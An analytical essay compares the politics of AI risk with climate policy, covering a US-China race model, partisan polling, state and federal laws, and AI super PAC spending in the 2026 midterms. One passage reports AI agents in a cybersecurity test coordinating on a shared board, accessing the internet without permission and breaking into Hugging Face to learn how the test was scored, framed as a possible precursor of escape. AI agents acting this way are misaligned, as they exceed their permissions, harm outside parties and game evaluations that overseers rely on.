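American politicians opposed the Kyoto Protocol partly because it did not limit China's emissions. The same worry is stronger for AI, because a country that pauses development alone may fall behind in military and economic power, in addition to losing money from the pause. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* treats the race between the United States and China as the main obstacle to slowing down.

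But an AI that escaped control would also harm the country that built it, whereas American carbon does most of its damage abroad. To see why this matters, suppose two countries each choose whether to pause or race. A country that races alone gains 10 points from its lead, and the other loses 10. If either races, there is some chance of a disaster in which each would lose 100 points. The table gives the average result.

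| | If the chance of disaster is 5% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 each | 0 each |
| One races alone | Racer +5, other −15 | Racer −10, other −30 |
| Both race | −5 each | −20 each |

At 5%, this is another prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and end up worse off than if both had paused. At 20%, each country does better by doing whatever it expects its rival to do, whether that is pausing or racing. Two governments that believed the 20% figure could therefore keep an agreement to pause without penalties, as long as each could see that the other was complying.

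Agreement among experts could matter more for AI than it did for climate change, because it might change what each government thinks is in its own interest. But both governments would have to accept the experts' view, and they would need a way to check each other's data centres. Chan and colleagues recommend developing such methods before anyone needs them.

### Speed and warning signs

Climate policy requires politicians to spend money for the benefit of people decades from now. If the more worried AI researchers are right, the danger from AI could arrive while today's leaders are still in office, which would give them a personal reason to act but much less time. Scientists took 26 years to go from calling human influence on the climate "discernible" to calling it "unequivocal", and Congress still has not set a limit on greenhouse gases. Anthropic says that the share of its AI research that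 its systems carried out with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months, between March and August 2026.

AI has already had an event something like the discovery of the ozone hole. In July 2026 OpenAI set about 1,200 AI agents to work on separate cybersecurity tests. The agents set up a shared message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an outside investigation, about 700 of them took part, mostly to find out how the test was scored. The attack gave Coxon a concrete example to point to in the warning two months later, and senators from both parties questioned OpenAI about it.

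Chan and colleagues see the incident as an illustration of how a future system might escape permanently. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call it a failure of ordinary computer security, with ordinary remedies. Nobody fell ill or died, so it lacks the kind of personal threat that ozone loss posed through skin cancer. Warning signs also help only if smaller failures come before a catastrophic one, which nobody can guarantee.

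### Old veto points and missing remedies

An American AI law needs the same 60 votes in the Senate as a climate law. Existing policy again favours the industry, because companies may build anything the law doesn't forbid. AI regulators also have no equivalent of the Clean Air Act, which the EPA could at least try to apply to carbon dioxide. No American agency has a broad duty to act on dangerous AI, so expert agreement alone would not trigger any government action. The Supreme Court's recent decisions also make it risky to stretch an old law to cover AI.

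A single U.S. state has more power over AI than over the climate. If California limits its own emissions, the rest of the world's emissions continue. Several of the leading AI companies are based in California, so a state law there can regulate much of the industry, unless Congress overrides it.

The remedies for AI risk are less developed than those for climate change. Engineers know how to replace a coal plant, but nobody yet knows how to make sure that an AI more capable than its overseers will do what they intend. Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by other AI systems as an unsolved problem. Governments can require companies to report incidents, admit independent auditors and test systems on isolated networks. These measures are cheap compared with rebuilding an energy system, and expert agreement could plausibly help to pass them, but they would not make a superhuman system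 safe. If that required a long pause, governments would face a high cost, powerful opponents and a suspicious rival all at once, much as they did at Kyoto.

### Laws without a consensus

Governments have begun to regulate AI without waiting for experts to agree. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. But this law also began to loosen after it passed. In the summer of 2026, the EU postponed the act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028.

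California, New York and Illinois have passed AI laws too. California's governor vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024 after heavy industry opposition, then signed a milder one in September 2025. The new law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's law, signed that December, is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Like Sweden's carbon tax, these laws show that a credible concern can be enough to pass a measure when it is affordable. But they mostly require disclosure, and Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must measure.

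Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early October 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator sets rules, and ban superintelligent systems altogether, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The bill would cost the industry far more than any law the states have passed.

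On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It could make a law less likely if politicians decide that the companies are already dealing with the problem. Some of the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* expect governments to act late because voluntary restraint takes the place of rules. The accord could also make a law easier to pass, since companies that already pay for an auditor have less to lose when a government requires one.

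## Is AI risk becoming a partisan issue?

A federal AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, and neither party has held that many seats since early 2010, so its chances depend on whether Democrats and Republicans can still agree. The best record of what their voters think comes from Pew, which has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the share in each party who were more concerned, from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026).

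| Year | Republicans | Democrats | More worried party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans, by 13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans, by 9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats, by 1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats, by 7 |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern fell ten points among Republicans and rose ten points among Democrats. Most of the change came from conservative Republicans, among whom concern fell 14 points, and liberal Democrats, among whom it rose from 45% to 63%. Concern among moderates in both parties hardly changed.

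*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that Pew interviewed 5,023 people for the 2025 round, so a seven-point gap is probably too wide to be chance. But it is much smaller than the 54-point gap that now separates the parties on whether global warming has begun. Some people may also have changed party instead of changing their minds. Because the question is about daily life, someone who answers "concerned" may be thinking of homework or customer service rather than catastrophe.

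### What the parties disagree about

Other polls cover AI rules and particular dangers. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran a national poll in April 2025. Fox News (2026) polled registered voters, and the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2026) tested proposals drawn from bills in Congress and from international organisations. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports on a September survey by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) polled likely voters in Georgia, and The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) draws on a survey about data centres.

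| What people agreed with | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government should strictly regulate AI | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| Create a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI | Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | 85% | 79% | 6 |
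| Make a treaty to regulate large-scale AI | Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | 82% | 78% | 4 |
| Put protecting the public interest before promoting innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Coordinate AI rules with other countries instead of acting alone | Fox News, May 2026 | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 |
| Oppose data centres in their own community | The Conversation, August 2026 | 76% | 52% | 24 |
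| AI is developing "too fast" | AP-NORC, September 2026 | About three quarters | About half | Over 20 |
| Government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 | 82% | 61% | 21 |

The gap between the parties on regulation is 12 points in the table's first poll, from April 2025, and 21 points in its last, from October 2026, but the polls are too different to establish that the parties are drifting apart. The first asked adults across the country about "strict" regulation, while the last asked voters in one state, weeks before an election, to choose between the government and the companies. Differences in wording can easily produce a nine-point change.

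Eichen and colleagues also reported that party made no significant difference to views on regulation after adjusting for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. This is only limited evidence that the parties agree. Most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so adjusting for ideology removes much of what divides the parties.

Voters disagree least about losing control of AI. Eight in ten, including most people in both parties, want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, as Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In a Politico poll the same month, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, as Goddard reported in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026). A voter who thinks the chance is 1% could honestly give the same answer as one who thinks it is 50%, so the poll doesn't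 show how many expect it to happen.

Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, a reversal since 2024. That year, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026, the Republican figure had barely changed, at 68%, while the Democratic figure had risen to 75%.

Data centres divide the parties more, although in the national poll even most Republicans oppose having one nearby. In Georgia, 79% of Democrats but only 47% of Republicans opposed building more of them. People's reasons are mostly local, so opposition to data centres is a poor measure of concern about an AI catastrophe. When the researchers writing in The Conversation asked opponents why they objected, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Another 13% expressed a general distrust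 of AI and the industry.

Competition with China seems to divide voters on how fast to develop AI. In a 2024 poll covered by TIME, 75% of each party preferred a careful approach over being the first country with extremely powerful AI. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, from December 2025, eight in ten voters still chose caution over racing to stay ahead of countries like China, with Democrats favoring caution somewhat more than Republicans. When the Politico poll specified that caution might mean the United States falling behind, respondents split on whether that was acceptable. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. Yet Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority supported stricter rules even if the United States might fall behind, again with a clear difference between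 the parties.

The two questions about other countries in the table show how much wording matters. Republicans were almost as likely as Democrats to support a treaty, but only about 40% of them wanted to coordinate with other countries when the alternative was acting independently. The Maryland researchers also explain proposals before asking people's opinion, which ordinary pollsters don't. A Republican may like a specific treaty but dislike "coordination" as a general idea. In a real debate in Congress, opponents would make sure voters heard the treaty described in those general terms.

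Americans seem to trust the government more when their own party holds the White House. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had replaced Republicans as the party more sceptical of the government's ability to regulate AI. In Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were confident that the government could regulate AI properly, compared with 36% of all voters. So the people who most want regulation are also the least likely to trust the officials who would currently carry it out.

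### What politicians did

Republican officials were less supportive of regulating AI than Democrats well before AI was a national issue. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys, each of about 500 elected officials from counties, towns and townships. The first was in spring 2022 and the second was a year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The share who said that the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16.

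The officials agreed much more about what AI would do than about policy. Voters showed a similar pattern in 2025, when Republicans were as worried about AI as Democrats but less likely to want strict regulation. People can worry about a technology without trusting the government to deal with it, and Republicans have long trusted regulators less than Democrats have.

Senator Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, tried to develop a bipartisan AI law in 2023 and held nine closed meetings between senators, technology executives and other experts. Bills on election deepfakes, high-risk systems and personal data had support from both parties, but none became law. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, think the secrecy contributed to the failure, because neither the press nor the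 public learned enough about the proposals to push for them.

The parties' national leaders moved apart in 2025. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. In May the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote, with no Democratic support. The bill would have preempted, or overridden, state laws regulating AI for ten years. The Senate's version would have denied states that regulated AI a share of $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure. State attorneys general and legislators from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

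The Senate's vote is the strongest evidence of agreement between the parties, but the 99–1 margin overstates how much they agreed. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed the amendment to remove the ban after a compromise she had been negotiating fell apart. Once it was clear that the ban would fail, even Ted Cruz, the Republican who had championed it, voted to remove it. Senators were also voting to let states keep regulating AI, which is much easier than agreeing on a federal rule. The Senate's 95–0 vote before Kyoto had likewise brought together senators who agreed on little else.

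In December 2025 Trump returned to the idea without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his officials considered too burdensome. The order can't override state laws by itself, so it depends on the courts. In September 2026, after Amodei had called for a slower pace, Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. Democrats called for binding rules instead. The bill to halt advanced development also came from Casar, a Democrat, and Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats.

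Not all Republicans in office have followed Trump on AI. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri sponsored a bill with a Democrat that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to federal testing. Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah has proposed evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who many people expect will run for president again, has distanced himself from Trump's support for the industry. By contrast, almost no Republicans in Congress still broke with their party on climate by 2010.

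### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026 (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, *The AI factions*, 2026). That is a large share for a subject that hardly featured in the previous election, but the question combined AI with data centres, so the 56% would include voters angry about electricity bills as well as those who fear extinction.

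Two networks of super PACs spent most of the AI money. Super PACs are committees that may spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic and its staff. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, concentrated on defeating candidates they considered too close to the industry. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit (2026), Gage and the Associated Press (2026).

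| Group | Reported spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won, with two races still uncalled |
| Public First | Over $63 million, by its own count | 10 of the 17 it backed won |
| Tomorrow Together | $6.5 million | All six candidates it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Not given | All five it opposed in the general election lost |

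These records are weak evidence of the groups' influence. A group can raise its win rate by backing candidates in safe seats, and Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money that way. It lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists. In the most expensive, it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Gage counts eleven wins out of eleven for the two smaller groups, but both opposed the same Ohio senator, so they defeated ten people. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

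The same swing probably explains Public First's results. Most of the Democrats it backed won, and most of the Republicans lost. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the closest races, most Republicans supported by either side of the AI fight also lost. In one Florida district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat and Public First backed the Republican, and the Democrat won.

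The clearest fight over AI policy took place inside the Democratic Party. In a June primary in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who helped write New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to another Democrat who also campaigned on AI safety. The attack may have hurt the industry more than it helped. OpenAI staff objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, and in October the network's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again.

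The groups' own spending totals don't match the official ones. Leading the Future and Public First together report at least $117 million. Federal filings up to 6 November show $72.3 million for all the AI-focused super PACs, including the smaller groups, and another tracker that Stan cites gives $79 million. The filings count "independent expenditures", which are mainly advertisements urging people to vote for or against a named candidate for federal office. They leave out several things a group may include in its own total:

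- Spending on state elections, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida.
- Advertisements that praise or criticise a politician's position without asking for a vote, which a non-profit such as Public First's can run.
- Polling, staff and grants to other organisations.
- Late spending that committees had not yet reported. The final reports were due in December.

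Incomplete records probably explain part of the difference. Gage gives $3.2 million for the Graham race, based on the filings, while press reports give $4.8 million.

AI may have helped the Democrats, but it is hard to say how much. Among opponents of data centres in the August survey, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Opposition was still linked to planning to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and background. But voters who turned against Trump for other reasons may also have turned against the data centres he supports. Local votes are better evidence of how people feel about the data centres themselves. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states, including in Kansas and other places that usually elect Republicans.

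### After the election

Democratic strategists now want to make AI their party's issue. Tomorrow Together announced $1.1 million of research into how to talk to voters about AI, to coincide with a party conference in Denver. Rob Flaherty, one of its founders, said that voters had not known whom to trust on AI when the campaign began, and that Trump had since given Democrats the lead. Segye Ilbo's *美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야"* reports a poll of 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six early states, in which 83% wanted the next presidential nominee to refuse money from AI companies and 88% wanted a promise to pass a comprehensive AI law in the first year. Organisers presented the results at a meeting hosted by Who Decides, which campaigns for AI regulation, so neither the timing nor the questions were neutral.

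Before the election, voters did not clearly favor Democrats on AI. Rothschild reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) that in mid-September slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats on the issue. A week later, Rasmussen Reports found a significant advantage for Democrats in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own. Pollsters get results this inconsistent when most people haven't yet connected an issue with a party.

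The new majority will take over in January 2027, and Hickok and Rotenberg want its leader to hold the public hearings that Schumer didn't. But Trump can veto what it passes, and the Senate's 60-vote rule still applies, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028. Some of the politicians it spent money to support may not take its side. Donalds endorsed state AI rules after accepting its help, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails.

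### Is AI following the climate pattern?

On climate, politicians split first and voters followed their party's leaders. AI loosely fits this order. The partisan gap in Pew's polling disappeared within months of Trump's return to office and reversed a year later. Opinions of AI companies changed over the same period. Democrats and Republicans rated the companies about equally in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them, according to a Washington Times (2026) report on the Axios Harris poll of company reputations. The change was also largest among strong liberals and strong conservatives, who follow their parties' leaders most closely.

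However, Republican concern had already fallen four points between 2023 and 2024, while Trump was out of office. A new president also changes other things, such as whom people blame for what they see in the news. Trump's supporters have not simply adopted his position on AI either. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, 73% of Republicans put safety before innovation. While 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40% approved of his AI policy. Another 42% had no view of that policy, and a clear signal from party leaders could still sway them.

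AI also differs from climate change in that concern has risen sharply in both parties at once. The largest one-year change in Pew's series came between 2022 and 2023, when concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. The rise followed the release of ChatGPT, which people could try for themselves, and was not caused by any party leader. Republican officials moved towards regulation in the same year. With climate change, the weather rarely changed many minds at once. A frightening AI incident might move both parties in the same direction again. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a month after Pew's latest survey, so its figures can't show whether that incident had this effect.

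Some researchers think Republicans turned against climate science partly because they kept hearing about it from Democrats. There is little sign of such a reaction on AI so far. Republican concern fell by only one point between June 2025 and June 2026, while Democratic concern rose by five, so the parties moved apart mainly because Democrats became more worried. But Democrats did most of their campaigning on AI after June. The next round of Pew's survey will be the first after an election in which one party made AI regulation its cause. A sharp drop in Republican concern would suggest a backlash, but it could also mean that Republicans had finally followed Trump. Telling the two apart would take an experiment with party labels.

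For now, the parties are roughly where they were on climate in the late 1990s, when their voters held similar views but their leaders had begun to diverge. In most polls, clear majorities of Republicans still support regulating AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that majorities in both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate it. On climate, the gap between the parties' voters grew to more than 30 points about a decade after the late 1990s.

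### Should advocates avoid taking sides?

Many people who work on AI safety want to keep it from becoming a Democratic cause, partly because Trump will be president until January 2029 and anyone who expects dangerous systems before then needs Republicans to act. They also think climate campaigners made it easy for opponents to present climate change as part of a left-wing agenda. They worry that someone who warns about AI and also comments on immigration or housing gives conservatives a reason to doubt the warning. They want advocates to offer each party its own reasons to act. Republicans who care little about extinction may want to protect children from chatbots, defend the powers of the states or restrain big technology companies. Public First spent money in both parties on the principle that both have to treat the issue as their own.

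Others think this caution wastes an opportunity. A party takes up a cause when it expects the cause to win votes, and Democrats now expect this one to. Schumer's bipartisan talks produced no law, and most of Public First's Republican candidates lost. Some critics on the left go further and argue that safety researchers who kept their distance from the left became too trusting of business. Many joined the companies now racing one another instead of opposing them from outside.

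The critics can also point out that the climate policy defeats of 1993 and 1997 came before voters had split by party, so polarization did not cause them. AI policy already looks similar. About eight in ten voters in each party support some form of regulation, but Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive law, so keeping voters united would not by itself be enough to pass one.

This argument is a good reason not to expect too much from bipartisanship, but a weaker reason to give up on it. Democrats could pass their climate subsidies in 2022 without Republican votes only because they used a budget bill. A rule requiring companies to test their models before release is neither a tax nor spending, so it would be hard to pass this way unless the Senate changed its procedure. A Democratic president could issue executive orders instead, but the next Republican president could revoke them, as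 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

One party can do much more to defend laws than to pass them. California and New York already regulate most of the leading AI companies, and 41 senators can block a federal law that would override state rules. Democrats could therefore protect those rules by voting together, unless the courts side with Trump's task force. Passing new national rules is harder, and advocates depend heavily on Republicans like DeSantis. If he ran for president on restraining AI, Republican primary voters would hear the case from a member of their own party, as they last did on climate in 2008, when McCain was the nominee.
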